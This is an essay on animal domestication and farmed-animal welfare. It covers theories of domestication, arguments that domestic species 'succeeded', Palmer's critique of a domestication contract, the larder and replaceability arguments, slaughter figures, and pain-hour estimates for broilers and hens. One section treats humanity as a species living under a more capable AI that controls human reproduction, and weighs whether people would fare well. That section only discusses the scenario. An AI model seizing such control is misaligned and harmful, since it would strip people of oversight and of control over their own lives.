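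This fits cereals well, and also the earliest domestic animals. Larson and Fuller argue that nobody could have set out to make the first domestic animal, because nobody had ever seen one. But some researchers doubt that wolves gradually became domesticated by scavenging. In *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (2021), James Serpell argues that Ice Age hunter-gatherers probably left too little waste to support a population of wolves, and that people more likely raised captured pups. Genomic evidence alone isn't enough to determine which account is right. Even if Serpell is right, the people who adopted pups may not have meant to create dogs.

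Foragers knew that seeds grow and managed wild plants on purpose, which is a frequent objection to Rindos. But people can intend a bigger harvest next year without intending a new kind of plant. His account does fail for horses and hamsters, which people set out to domesticate. The prey and directed routes also seem to require intention, and *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* notes that only humans have shown the deliberate behaviour these routes need.

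The evidence therefore supports the view that animals sometimes approached people first, but not the popular claim that they "chose" domestication. A friendly approach was also not enough for domestication to happen. Reed points out that manatees and sea otters barely flee from people, and he thought they would be easy to domesticate, but nobody has tried.

### Smaller brains, harmful mutations and dependence on care

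A dog's brain is about a quarter smaller than that of a wolf of the same body weight. The reduction is about a third in pigs and nearer a sixth in horses. The usual explanation is that people took over finding food and watching for predators, so selection no longer favoured the energy-intensive brain tissue needed for those tasks.

Most domestic mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, but the reduction is neither steady nor always permanent. *Evolution of relative brain size in dogs* (Garamszegi et al., 2023) found that modern breeds have larger brains for their size than breeds closer to wolves. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle et al., 2023) compared farmed, feral and wild American mink and found that escaped farm mink had regained nearly all of the lost brain size within about 50 generations. Hecht and colleagues (2021)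 scanned the brains of the Novosibirsk foxes and found more grey matter in the tame line than in ordinary farm foxes, the opposite of what one would expect if tameness itself shrank brains. Brain size also doesn't measure intelligence directly, since dogs outdo wolves at some tasks that involve people.

Domestication can also let harmful mutations build up. In a small breeding population, chance can outweigh selection. Selection stops reliably removing a mutation when its harm is below roughly 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding animals. That threshold is 0.01 percent with 5,000 breeders and 1 percent with 50. A harmful mutation can also spread because it lies next to a gene that breeders want. Marsden and colleagues (2016), in *Bottlenecks and selective sweeps during domestication have increased deleterious genetic variation in dogs*, estimated that dogs carry a 2 to 3 percent higher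 burden of harmful mutations than grey wolves.

It is unclear how much of this damage dates from domestication itself. *A re-evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence* (Allaby, Ware and Kistler, 2019) found that early crops lost diversity gradually, with little sign of the sudden population crash that textbooks describe. Ancient horse genomes show that diversity fell most sharply in the last few centuries, when breeders began to keep closed pedigrees. This evidence suggests that modern breeding caused much of the damage, although the pigs of northern China show that some losses came early.

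People sometimes cared for individual animals very early. Marsh and colleagues cite a dog from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany that lived about 14,300 years ago and had illnesses that would have killed it without prolonged human care. Some domestic animals now need care because of how people bred them. Wild sheep shed their wool, but Merinos need shearing, and in 2015 a shearer in Australia took about 41 kg of wool from a stray Merino that had not been shorn for several years. Belgian Blue cattle have such large muscles that vets deliver around nine in ten purebred calves by caesarean.

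Dependence on this scale is typical of particular breeds more than of domesticated animals in general. Soay sheep live on the Scottish islands of St Kilda without shearing, feeding or veterinary care. In *A Dog's World* (2021), the philosopher Jessica Pierce and the biologist Marc Bekoff argue that many dogs could survive if humans disappeared, though large numbers would die in the transition. Their argument is more convincing for medium-sized mongrels than for breeds with very flat faces, many of which need surgery to give birth.

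## Whether growing numbers amount to success

Bulldogs are a popular and numerous breed, but some cannot give birth without surgery. Whether the breed is a success depends on what "success" means. The same definition determines whether premise 4 is true, the claim that what happened to domesticated and commensal species counts as faring well.

### Five meanings of success

Success can mean reproductive success, counted in gene copies, or the welfare of individuals. It can also mean persistence, or how long a lineage lasts. Coelacanths are rare fish, but their lineage is about 400 million years old. Two other measures are range, the area over which a species lives, and control over one's own life, which for an animal includes where it goes, what it does all day, and whether and with whom it mates.

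| | Gene copies | Persistence | Range | Welfare | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chicken | Very many | Strains are decades old and need people | Almost worldwide, mostly in sheds | Poor on most intensive farms | Almost none |
| Wolf | Few | Very old lineage that doesn't need people | Much of the northern hemisphere, but less than before | Mixed; hunger and injury are common | High |
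| Dairy cow | Many | Cattle go back about 10,000 years; high-yielding breeds need people | Almost worldwide | Varies a lot between farms | Little |
| Street dog | Many | Dogs go back at least 15,800 years; many could live without people | Almost worldwide | Mixed; hunger and disease are common | Considerable |
| Wheat | Very many | About 10,000 years as a crop; needs people to sow it | More land than any other crop | Does not apply | Does not apply |

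The scores for gene copies describe whole populations, so they don't show how few individuals reproduce. Broilers, the chickens that farmers raise for meat, have multiplied as few birds ever have, but almost all of them die without offspring. Farmers usually slaughter them at about six weeks, and hens begin to lay only at around five months. A much smaller breeding flock supplies the next generation.

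Wheat does as well as any of the animals on the measures that apply to it, and there is no good evidence that a wheat plant can feel anything. A species can therefore have many gene copies and a wide range without any of its members being better off. Animals can also multiply without giving up control. Street dogs far outnumber wolves, yet they choose their own mates and mostly go where they like.

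### Budiansky and Pollan: domestication as a winning strategy

The journalist Stephen Budiansky made a well-known case for domestication as a success in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), subtitled *Why Animals Chose Domestication*. According to Dickison's review of the book, Budiansky starts from traits the domesticated species already shared. They were sociable generalists that did well on disturbed ground, such as forest edges. Some also kept juvenile traits into adulthood (neoteny), and so remained curious and willing to beg for food. These animals got food and protection from people and gradually lost the defences they had needed in the wild.

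On this view both sides gained. Even cattle raised for slaughter get "species protection, the survival of their kind", according to another review of the book, First Things' *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*. Budiansky also thinks individual animals gain. In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, the philosopher Clare Palmer (1997) quotes his remark that freedom from predators, starvation and parasites should not be "dismissed casually".

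The extinction of the aurochs supports Budiansky's claim about survival. But the main danger to aurochs was people, so domestication largely protected cattle from the same species that kept them. Joining the stronger species may well have been the better option for a wild ox, but only because that species had made staying wild so dangerous.

Michael Pollan (2001), in *The Botany of Desire*, made a similar case for plants, using the apple, the tulip, cannabis and the potato. According to Penguin Random House's *Teacher's Guide* to the book, some plants spread their genes by appealing to what animals want, as when a bee comes for nectar and carries away pollen. People who plant sweet apples or good potatoes spread those plants' genes in much the same way. Pollan therefore thinks it makes as much sense to say that plants domesticated people as that people domesticated plants. Elsewhere he applies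 the idea to lawns, where mowing holds back the trees that would otherwise replace the grass. He also asks why people admire the wolf when the dog is "natural history's big winner".

Plants do not plan, so "strategy" here can only mean that people copied the variants they liked. Read that way, Pollan's claim is correct for gene copies and range but weaker for persistence. He acknowledged in an interview, *Evolution of plants as explained in Michael Pollan's new book*, that many garden plants cannot live outside a garden and are in trouble once people's tastes change.

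### Harari: evolutionary success with individual suffering

In *Were animals the main victims of history?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that domesticated species are an evolutionary success, contrasting 80,000 giraffes with 1.5 billion cattle. But he thinks farmed cows and chickens are "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived". He considers this gap between evolutionary success and individual suffering one of the most important lessons of history.

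In his book *Sapiens*, Harari compares a wild rhinoceros, one of the last of its kind, with a calf that spends its short life in a tiny box. He thinks the rhinoceros is probably more contented. Neither animal's contentment depends on how numerous its species is.

A species' numbers can rise because individual lives get worse. Suppose a farmer keeps 10,000 broilers in a shed, slaughters them at 42 days, and spends ten days cleaning the shed before the next flock. The shed then produces about seven flocks, or 70,000 birds, a year. If the farmer let each bird live for a year, it would produce fewer than 10,000. Killing the birds young multiplies the number of chickens that ever live, but deprives each of them of most of its possible life.

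A benefit to a lineage need not benefit its members. Population size depends on births and deaths, so how the animals feel matters to it only when it affects one or the other. In the wild it often does, because a lame or starving animal usually leaves fewer young. On a farm, people supply the food and decide which animals breed, so a lineage can grow even if its members are in pain, as long as they gain weight or give milk. Palmer doubts that a species can be better or worse off at all. She asks whether humanity would be in a better state if aliens invaded and bred huge numbers of people for fat, docility and large babies.

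Harari's comparison with the wild is weaker. He gives the natural lifespan of wild chickens as seven to twelve years and says that, though most died much earlier, they had a fair chance of living a respectable number of years. That is probably too generous. If a wild hen hatches twenty chicks in her life and the population stays the same size, only about two of them survive to replace their parents. Most of the others die young, from cold, hunger or predators. A short life on a farm is therefore not necessarily worse than a typical life in the wild, and much depends on the conditions on the farm. Harari acknowledges in *Sapiens* that some domesticated animals, such as pets and sheep kept for wool, often lived comfortably.

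In *History's Biggest Fraud*, a chapter of *Sapiens*, Harari argues that something similar happened to humans when wheat domesticated them. He says farming produced more food in total, but the extra food went into population growth and a pampered elite, while the average farmer worked harder and ate worse than the average forager. Many early farmers' skeletons are shorter and show more disease than those of earlier foragers, although the pattern varies by region. If Harari is right, humans have already gone through a change that multiplied their numbers and made most of their lives harder, without a stronger species involved.

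### The "domesticated animal contract"

Budiansky describes domestication as a bargain between animals and people, and the philosopher J. Baird Callicott has called it an unspoken social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement in which people give up some freedom in exchange for protection. In Thomas Hobbes's version, people in a lawless "state of nature" live in constant fear of each other, so they submit to a sovereign who keeps the peace. Palmer identifies four features that nearly all social contract theories share and checks whether domestication has them.

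The contract moves its parties from one condition to another, as domestication does by taking animals out of the wild and into human society.

Parties to a contract give up some freedom, and domesticated animals clearly do too. Breeding also changes their bodies and behaviour until many of them could not survive in the wild, a loss that no human contract imposes.

The parties to a contract are free and equal, understand it, and consent to it. Animals cannot consent explicitly, so Palmer considers two substitutes. Under tacit consent, anyone who accepts the benefits of an arrangement counts as having agreed to it. Budiansky's account of animals that came to people for food might qualify, but Palmer replies that the history is disputed and may never be settled. Even if wolves did come for scraps, taking a scrap does not amount to agreeing to let people breed one's descendants. Hypothetical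 consent avoids the history by asking what the animals would have agreed to if they had understood the offer, but the answer depends on whether they gain from the arrangement.

Both kinds of consent also require an alternative. Hobbes's subjects may resist a sovereign who threatens their lives, but a broiler chicken has nowhere else to live. Palmer says this makes a mockery of consent, like claiming that she agreed to be human by being born. She makes an exception for animals that can live as feral ones. The exception is sizeable, since Soay sheep, escaped mink and many street dogs manage without an owner. The objection is strongest for the animals that people have changed most.

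A social contract is supposed to benefit everyone in it, and Palmer argues that the benefit has to go to individuals, since they are the ones who make social contracts. A pet typically gets food and protection for life, while a farm animal gets them only until slaughter. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, thinks that for farm animals a free life outweighs this protection, while Budiansky thinks the reverse. Palmer does not try to settle that disagreement.

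She concludes that people should stop talking about a contract with animals, because the idea makes control look like agreement. She leaves open whether domestication was good for the animals on balance. Defenders of the idea could answer that a contract also creates duties. Callicott thinks mechanized farming breaks the contract, and Budiansky thinks people break it whenever animals end up worse off than they would be in the wild. But duties don't need a contract, since parents owe care to babies who never agreed to anything. Publishers Weekly also complained in its review of Budiansky's *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that he doesn't explain how his theory would make people take their obligations to animals more seriously.

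### The pig's interest in bacon

Another defence of farming holds that the animals gain by existing. In *Social Rights and Duties* (1896), the English writer Leslie Stephen claimed that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be no pigs. The campaigner Henry Salt replied that December with *The Philosopher and the Pig*, in which a pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted it about being born, "nor did I purchase life on condition of my own butchery". Salt later named Stephen's reasoning the "Logic of the Larder" in a chapter of *The Humanities of Diet* (1914).

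Salt's main objection was that it makes no sense to compare existing with not existing. A living person can be glad to be alive, but no pig exists before its birth to want life, so people cannot claim gratitude from an animal for creating it. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923), Salt recalls an 1883 parliamentary debate in which a defender of pigeon-shooting said that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that the question was about a pigeon that already existed, not one before existence.

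Comparing a life with nonexistence may make sense, however. Most people would say that a life of unbroken agony is worse than no life, and if so, it is hard to see why a happy life could not be better than none. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, points out that the argument needs only the weaker claim that an animal has no complaint about being created if its life is not worse than nonexistence. Without a principle like this, hardly anyone would be justified in having children.

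Salt's other objection is harder to answer. Heikkinen quotes him as saying that Stephen's reasoning had been "the plea of the slave-breeder" and would equally excuse cannibals who bred their victims for food. In *The Diner's Defence* (2020), Abelard Podgorski similarly imagines a culture in which parents treat their first two children well, then have more to abuse for pleasure. The later children are glad to be alive and would not exist without the custom, but that obviously doesn't justify the abuse.

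Podgorski argues that the custom consists of two separate acts, since the parents first create a child and then beat it. The child owes its life only to the first act, and once it exists, the parents could treat it well. The same goes for a farmer who breeds a pig and then puts it in a small cage. Even if the pig has no complaint about being born, it has one about the cage.

### Replaceability

Singer accepts a limited version of the larder argument for different reasons. As a utilitarian, he cares about the total happiness in the world, whoever has it. If a farmer kills a steer that would have had five more good years, the world loses those years. But the farmer can make up the loss by breeding another steer that would not otherwise have existed and that enjoys five equally good years. Philosophers call this replaceability. It justifies eating meat only when the animals have good lives and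 others take their place. For much of his career, Singer held that replaceability does not apply to self-aware beings with plans for the future, which would exempt most humans.

On the replaceability argument, replacing a dead steer makes the world better, even though the steer itself gains nothing. Reasoning of this kind can also favour large populations with poor lives. If welfare could be measured on a scale, a thousand animals with a welfare of 10 each would have a total of 10,000, and a million animals with a welfare of 1 each would have a total of a million. Judged by total welfare, the second population is a hundred times better, although each animal in it is much worse off. Derek Parfit called the human version of this result the "repugnant conclusion".

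Utilitarians disagree about whether to accept replaceability. Heikkinen reports that Tatjana Višak denies that creating an animal benefits it. Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan accept the basic idea, but argue that buying meat is very unlikely to be the best way to turn resources into welfare. This is a serious objection to defending farms by the happiness they create, because the land and feed could support other happy beings instead.

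### The diner's defence

Podgorski tries to defend eating meat without replaceability. He grants that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death is as bad for them as for people. His argument relies on a difference between farmers and their customers. A farmer who breeds a pig can treat it well, so he wrongs it if he treats it badly. Someone who buys pork affects only how many pigs farmers breed later. Those pigs will suffer, but they would never exist if she didn't buy it. She can't give the same pigs a better life, so if their lives are worth living, they have no complaint against her.

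To test this on a human case, Podgorski imagines a shopper who learns from an infallible oracle that buying a chocolate bar will lead to the birth of a boy, Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to be alive. Podgorski thinks buying the chocolate isn't wrong, though it would be if Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase only added to the abuse.

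The defence doesn't cover everything on a typical menu. Podgorski doubts that hens in battery cages have lives worth living, though he thinks beef cattle might. The defence also doesn't excuse farmers. Heikkinen adds that it probably doesn't cover milk, because a dairy cow first gives birth at about two and typically stays in production until she is between four and six. That leaves time for demand for milk to lead farmers to make her pregnant again. In that case the customer harms an animal that already exists, which would make milk worse than meat.

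Heikkinen also rejects the defence, partly because of the nonidentity problem. Suppose a government can either cut carbon emissions sharply or mostly carry on as before. Its choice will change which people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it will determine who exists. If the government carries on, the people who exist then will have worse lives than the different people who would have existed after the cuts. But they would not have existed otherwise, so by Podgorski's reasoning nobody has a complaint. Podgorski is willing to accept such conclusions. Heikkinen finds them unacceptable because they would undermine almost any duty to leave future generations better off.

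His other main example is a farm that breeds children for their organs. The children have painful diseases and die naturally at seven, and doctors then use their kidneys to save other people. The staff treat the children as well as possible, the children's lives are worth living, and no one could give the same children better ones. Nobody has made any of them worse off, yet the farm seems monstrous. *Why the diner is not defended* argues that defenders of the diner face a similar dilemma, since they must either permit the farming of humans or go back to arguing that animals matter less.

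One reply is that the organ farm uses children as a means, whereas Theodore's birth is only a side effect of buying chocolate. Heikkinen is unsure how much that difference matters, and is more inclined to say that buying the chocolate may be wrong too. On either reply, a life barely worth living does not justify everything people do to create it.

### Premise 4 when the species is humanity

If twenty billion humans lived under a more capable AI, they would have done well by the standards of gene copies and persistence. Persistence has some value, since extinction is one of the outcomes people fear most, and the record of cattle and dogs shows that a subordinate species can last. But most people don't value sheer numbers very highly. In most rich countries, couples now have too few children to replace themselves, and hardly anyone considers their lives failures because of it.

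The larder argument would help an AI even less than it helps farmers. People alive today do not owe their existence to an AI, so it could not cite their existence as a benefit that offsets any harm it did them. Later generations might owe it their existence, if it controlled human reproduction. But it would then be like a farmer rather than a diner, because it could both create people and decide how to treat them. By Podgorski's principle, they would have a complaint about any avoidable harm it did to them.

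Replaceability could even count against humanity. If total happiness is what matters, and an AI could create more of it by using the same land and energy for other beings, Matheny and Chan's objection to meat becomes a reason to replace humans. One could reply, as Singer long held, that beings with plans for their own future are not replaceable, but then one cannot also use replaceability to show that humans would fare well.

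The nonidentity problem affects how high to set the standard for success. People born under an AI would be different individuals from those who would have been born without it. If their lives were barely worth living, none of them would be worse off, because without the AI they would never have been born. Yet the outcome could still be much worse than one in which other people lived well. A fair test of whether humanity fared well therefore has to compare their lives with the lives humans could otherwise have had, not only with never existing.

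If premise 4 is about individual lives, it is true of some animals, including many well-kept dogs, but much less plausible for the animals that multiplied most. Farmers kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. If there are 400 million dogs, as Harari estimates, that is at least 175 chickens for every living dog.

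## How farmed animals live

About nine in ten of the land animals that farmers kill are chickens. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts the total for 2024 at 87.9 billion, including 4.2 billion ducks. The total grew 1.85 percent from 2023, about twice as fast as the human population. If species other than chickens and ducks stayed near their levels of a few years earlier, they made up a little under 5 billion, which leaves about 79 billion chickens.

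The species counts below are FAO figures listed in *Number of animals killed* (2023) by Viva!, a British vegan campaign group. They appear to be for 2021. The ages are typical of intensive farms.

| Animal | Killed for meat in a year | Usual age at slaughter | Possible lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 73.8 billion | 5 to 7 weeks | 5 to 8 years or more |
| Duck | 4.3 billion | 6 to 8 weeks | About 10 years |
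| Pig | 1.4 billion | About 6 months | 15 to 20 years |
| Sheep | 620 million | Under a year for lambs | 10 to 12 years |
| Turkey | 600 million | 3 to 5 months | About 10 years |
| Cattle | 330 million | 1.5 to 2 years for beef | 15 to 20 years |

These counts leave out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. They also leave out the male chicks that egg hatcheries kill, roughly six billion a year according to Sentient Media.

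Governments report farmed fish by weight, so nobody has a count. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, divided each species' tonnage by its typical weight at slaughter. They estimated that the 56 million tonnes farmed in 2019 came to 124 billion fish (range 78 to 171 billion), or about 450 grams each. Fishcount, the British group Mood works with, has since estimated 133 billion for 2022 (range 86 to 181 billion). Even the low end is about as large as the total for farmed land animals. Fishcount also estimates that farmers killed 630 billion crustaceans that year, though the true number could be about 50% higher or lower.

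### Animals killed and animals alive

The number of animals killed in a year can be much larger or smaller than the number alive at one time. If a population is steady and nearly all of it goes to slaughter, the two are related by a simple formula:

standing number = number killed per year × average lifespan in years

If the 79 billion chickens that farmers kill each year were all broilers killed at 42 days old, or 0.115 of a year, about 9 billion would be alive at any time. Cattle live much longer. About 1.5 billion are alive and farmers kill about 330 million a year, which implies an average life of four to five years. Farmers kill about 240 times as many chickens as cattle, but by this calculation only about six times as many broilers as cattle are alive at any time.

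The true number of living broilers is probably higher. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) gives shares that imply about 17 billion meat chickens alive at once. About 70 billion were killed a year at the time, so the average bird would have lived nearly thirteen weeks. Slow-growing breeds in China and village birds elsewhere live longer than six weeks, but FAO's head counts are also rough, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap each explains.

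For fish, the number alive at one time is closer to the number killed each year, because many farmed fish take a year or more to reach market weight. Fishcount estimated that between 73 and 180 billion farmed fish were alive at one time in 2015.

### How many live on factory farms

The usual estimate is that 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Anthis and Anthis produced it for the Sentience Institute, a research group, and warn that it relies heavily on figures from the Worldwatch Institute, whose method is unclear. They count virtually all farmed fish as factory-farmed too, which brings the share for all farmed animals to over 90 percent, but data on conditions in fish farms are scarce.

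The estimate for the United States has a better basis. The national farm census records how many animals each farm keeps, and the Environmental Protection Agency defines a "concentrated animal feeding operation" partly by size. A medium-sized chicken operation, for example, must have between 37,500 and 124,999 birds and confine them for at least 45 days a year (Our World in Data, *How many animals are factory-farmed?*, 2023). The Sentience Institute combines the two sources to estimate that 99 percent of American farmed animals live on factory farms, including more than 99.9 percent of broilers, 98.6 percent of pigs and 74.9 percent of cattle.

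These thresholds are an imperfect measure of living conditions. They are based on the number of animals per farm, not the space each animal has, and smaller farms can crowd their animals too. The classification also depends partly on how a farm handles its waste water. Cattle that graze for most of their lives and spend their last months in a feedlot count as factory-farmed.

Our World in Data considers 74 percent plausible for the world because farming is less intensive in most countries than in the United States. That comparison suggests the global share is below the US figure of 99 percent, but it doesn't favour 74 percent over 60 or 85. The figure is also several years old, and it describes animals alive at one time. The factory-farmed share of animals killed is probably higher, because broilers live short lives and are especially likely to be in intensive sheds. The evidence is good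 enough to say that most farmed animals are factory-farmed, but not to give a precise percentage.

### The broiler

A commercial broiler hatches in an incubator and spends its life on the floor of a shed with tens of thousands of others. European Union rules allow at most 42 kg of chicken per square metre. That is 19 birds at 2.2 kg, a common slaughter weight, so each bird has less floor space than the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

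Broilers now reach that weight in 34 to 35 days, according to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) showed how much of this speed is genetic. The University of Alberta had kept one strain unselected for growth since 1957 and another since 1978. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, with the same modern feed and housing. At 56 days the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kg, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg, a difference that came from breeding. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that the feed needed per kilogram of growth fell by about a third between the 1957 and 2005 birds, from 2.85 to 1.92 kg.

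Breast muscle grew faster than the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. Strain on the heart causes some birds to develop ascites, a build-up of fluid in the belly. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* says that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure, and most broilers reach slaughter. Trouble walking is more common. In a 2008 survey of British flocks, Knowles and colleagues found that more than a quarter of birds at about 40 days walked with obvious difficulty and about 3 percent could hardly walk.

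The parents of broilers have the same genetic potential for growth as their offspring, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*, but they have to stay healthy long enough to lay for most of a year. If they could eat as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to breed well. According to *Fighting Fat With Fat*, the industry's default solution is to restrict their feed. During rearing, they typically get between a quarter and a half of what they would choose to eat. They peck at empty feeders and at the floor, and some drink far more water than they need, which most researchers take as signs of hunger.

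### The caged hen and the sow

A hen in a conventional American cage has about 430 square centimetres of space, roughly two-thirds of a sheet of A4. She has no nest, no perch and no loose litter to bathe in, though hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying. She lays around 300 eggs a year, whereas a wild junglefowl lays perhaps a dozen. Making the shells takes calcium from her bones, and many hens break the keel, the ridge of the breastbone. Hens can live for eight years, but farmers usually replace them between 18 months and two years of age, when they lay fewer eggs.

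Hatcheries kill male chicks of laying breeds on the day they hatch, usually with gas or in a high-speed grinder. The males don't lay eggs, and they put on meat too slowly to compete with broilers, so rearing them would cost more than it would bring in.

Sows, the breeding females that produce pigs for meat, live longer than either kind of chicken. In much of the world, a sow spends most of each 16-week pregnancy in a gestation crate about 60 cm wide and two metres long, where she can stand up and lie down but not turn around. She then moves to a similar crate to give birth and nurse. This second crate saves space, but it is also meant to stop the sow, who weighs 200 kg or more, from crushing her piglets when she lies down. She has a little over two litters a year and goes to slaughter after three to five litters, at around three years old. Pressure sores and lameness are common, and many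 sows bite the bars for hours, especially when their feed is limited. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* reports that farmers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

### Counting hours in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, tries to measure such lives in hours of pain, by which it means any unpleasant physical or emotional experience. It sorts pain into four levels. Annoying pain doesn't interrupt what an animal is doing, while hurtful pain interrupts it and spoils some of the animal's pleasures. Disabling pain prevents most activity and enjoyment, and excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather die than bear it.

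For each ailment, researchers use published studies to estimate how long it lasts, how that time divides between the four levels of pain, and what share of animals get it. Suppose 40 percent of hens break a keel bone and each break causes 160 hours of disabling pain. The average across all hens is then 0.4 × 160 = 64 hours. In practice, the researchers enter ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from them.

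*Improving hen welfare* lists the institute's main results. It compares caged hens with cage-free hens, and conventional broilers with those raised to the European Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that includes slower-growing breeds and more space.

| Level of pain | Cage-free hen, compared with a caged one | Broiler under the Commitment, compared with a conventional one |
|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 36 seconds less (20%) | 25 seconds less (81%) |
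| Disabling | 275 hours less (64%) | 32 hours less (65%) |
| Hurtful | 2,314 hours less (57%) | 78 hours less (23%) |
| Annoying | 4,645 hours less (69%) | 15 hours more (5%) |

These percentages imply that a conventional broiler has about 50 hours of disabling pain and 340 hours of hurtful pain in its six-week life. For the caged hen, the three lower levels of pain add up to about 11,000 hours. But the researchers count only the 16 hours a day that a hen is awake, as Our World in Data notes, and a hen that lays for 18 months is awake for fewer than 9,000 hours. The totals therefore seem to count an hour twice when a hen has two ailments at once, so they are better read as a measure of burden than of elapsed time.

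Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested whether different researchers would arrive at the same numbers. Three poultry scientists independently repeated four of the institute's estimates, using only the studies the institute had cited. Agreement between two scientists was scored as the overlap of their ranges divided by the total span the ranges cover. If one scientist estimates 10 to 20 hours and another 15 to 30, the overlap is 5 hours and the span 20, for a score of 0.25. Average scores were mostly below 0.5, so the scientists were more confident than they should have been. They agreed most about how severe sudden injuries were, and less about long-lasting problems such as heat stress.

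The institute's estimates tended to be lower than the scientists', which counts against the suspicion that it exaggerates. Rethink Priorities found one possible exception, the institute's low estimate of heat stress in slower-growing broilers. The institute recommends these breeds, so the low figure could reflect either a bias towards reform or general caution. Four estimates are too few to tell which, and the institute now combines the judgments of several raters.

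Some researchers and farmers argue that cages protect hens from pecking by other birds and from injuries in falls, and some studies find lower death rates in cages. The institute's comparison includes several such injuries and still favours cage-free housing by a wide margin, mostly because it counts long periods of frustration as pain. Someone who doubts that a hen without a nest is in pain would find a much smaller benefit. The broiler reform is less open to this objection because it reduces every level of pain except the mildest, so almost any weighting of the levels favours it.

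### Why output and welfare come apart

Farmers can keep animals this way without disliking them. Suppose a cage holds five hens that each lay 300 eggs a year. Adding a sixth crowds them and cuts each hen's output to 280, but the cage now yields 1,680 eggs instead of 1,500. If an egg sells for 10 cents, the sixth hen's marginal product, meaning the value added by keeping one more individual, is $18. If her upkeep costs $12, the farmer profits by adding her, although all six hens are worse off. A seventh might cut output to 250 eggs each, or 1,750 total. She would add only $7, less than her upkeep, so the farmer stops at six.

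The farmer in this example protects the hens from the seventh bird only because that bird would cost more than it earned. The economist John McInerney made a similar point in 2004. Better care raises both welfare and output at first, but after that a farmer can raise output further only by pushing the animals harder, which lowers their welfare.

Farmers often do a good deal for their animals when better welfare also raises output. They vaccinate chickens and ventilate sheds because sick or overheated birds grow slowly and dead ones can't be sold. Dairy farmers install fans and sprinklers because cows give less milk in the heat. Breeding companies select against leg deformities and ascites in chickens because these also reduce output, and some of these problems have become less common even as the birds have come to grow faster.

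Slower growth is a case where the two conflict. A bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg needs 27 percent more feed energy than a fast-growing one, according to *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits*. Breeding for even faster growth would gain little, since the same paper predicts that reaching the biological limit would save only another 1.2 days. But farmers who went back to slower birds would have to pay for the extra feed, so they have good reason not to unless someone else covers that cost.

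Buyers and governments can change how farmers treat animals. The European Union banned barren cages for hens in 2012, though it still permits larger cages with a nest and perches. It also limits gestation crates to the first four weeks of a sow's pregnancy. Compassion in Food Business (2024) counted ten American states with bans on battery-cage egg production, but found no specific laws on minimum welfare standards for hens in China, Brazil or the United States as a whole. Germany and France have largely ended the killing of male chicks, and an Italian ban is due at the end of 2026. These bans became cheaper because machines can now determine a chick's sex inside the egg. Eggs from American hens sexed this way went on sale in 2025.

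Protection of this kind depends on continued support. When bird flu pushed up American egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days, and Arizona delayed its own requirement until 2034. Both states are on Compassion in Food Business's list of ten. In July the US Justice Department sued California over its egg rules, arguing that they raised prices. The Supreme Court had declined in June to hear another challenge to California's ban on selling pork from crated sows, which left the ban in place, but members of Congress then introduced a bill to override such state laws.

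In late 2025 several large restaurant chains in Britain, including KFC and Nando's, withdrew from the chicken commitment, citing the cost and emissions of slower-growing birds. But in January 2026 the British government opened a consultation on ending the remaining use of cages for hens by 2032.

The hens had no part in these decisions. Their usefulness gave people a reason to feed them and keep them alive, but they got more space because other people were concerned for them, and that concern had to compete with the price of eggs.

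### Which of these lives are worth living

Many people who accept that an animal can benefit from existing still doubt that a caged hen does. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), written with Jayson Lusk, the economist Bailey Norwood estimated how good or bad farmed animals' lives are on a scale from −10 to 10, where anything below zero is worse than not living. He gave beef cattle 6, broilers 3, pigs raised for meat −2, crated sows −7 and caged hens −8. Critics of factory farming mostly agree with him about the hens and sows but think his score for broilers is far too high.

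The pain estimates cannot settle whether a broiler's life is worth living, because they leave out pleasure and don't measure how much of it would make up for an hour of pain. A broiler that lives for 42 days is awake for about 672 hours. The following calculations generously assume that each of those hours would be good without pain. If an hour of disabling pain cancels four good hours and an hour of hurtful pain cancels half of one, the broiler's 50 hours of disabling pain and 340 hours of hurtful pain cancel 370 good hours, and its life is worth living. If an hour of disabling pain cancels ten good hours and an hour of hurtful pain cancels one, the total is 840 hours, and its life is not worth living.

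The result is even more sensitive to the weight given to excruciating pain. The estimates imply that the average conventional broiler experiences about 31 seconds of it, which hardly matters at moderate weights. But someone who thinks an hour of such pain outweighs 100,000 good hours would subtract about 860 hours for those 31 seconds. People who have never been in such pain may set the weight too low, and people who picture the worst cases may forget that most broilers never experience them. An average can also obscure differences within a shed, where some birds have tolerable lives and others have terrible ones.

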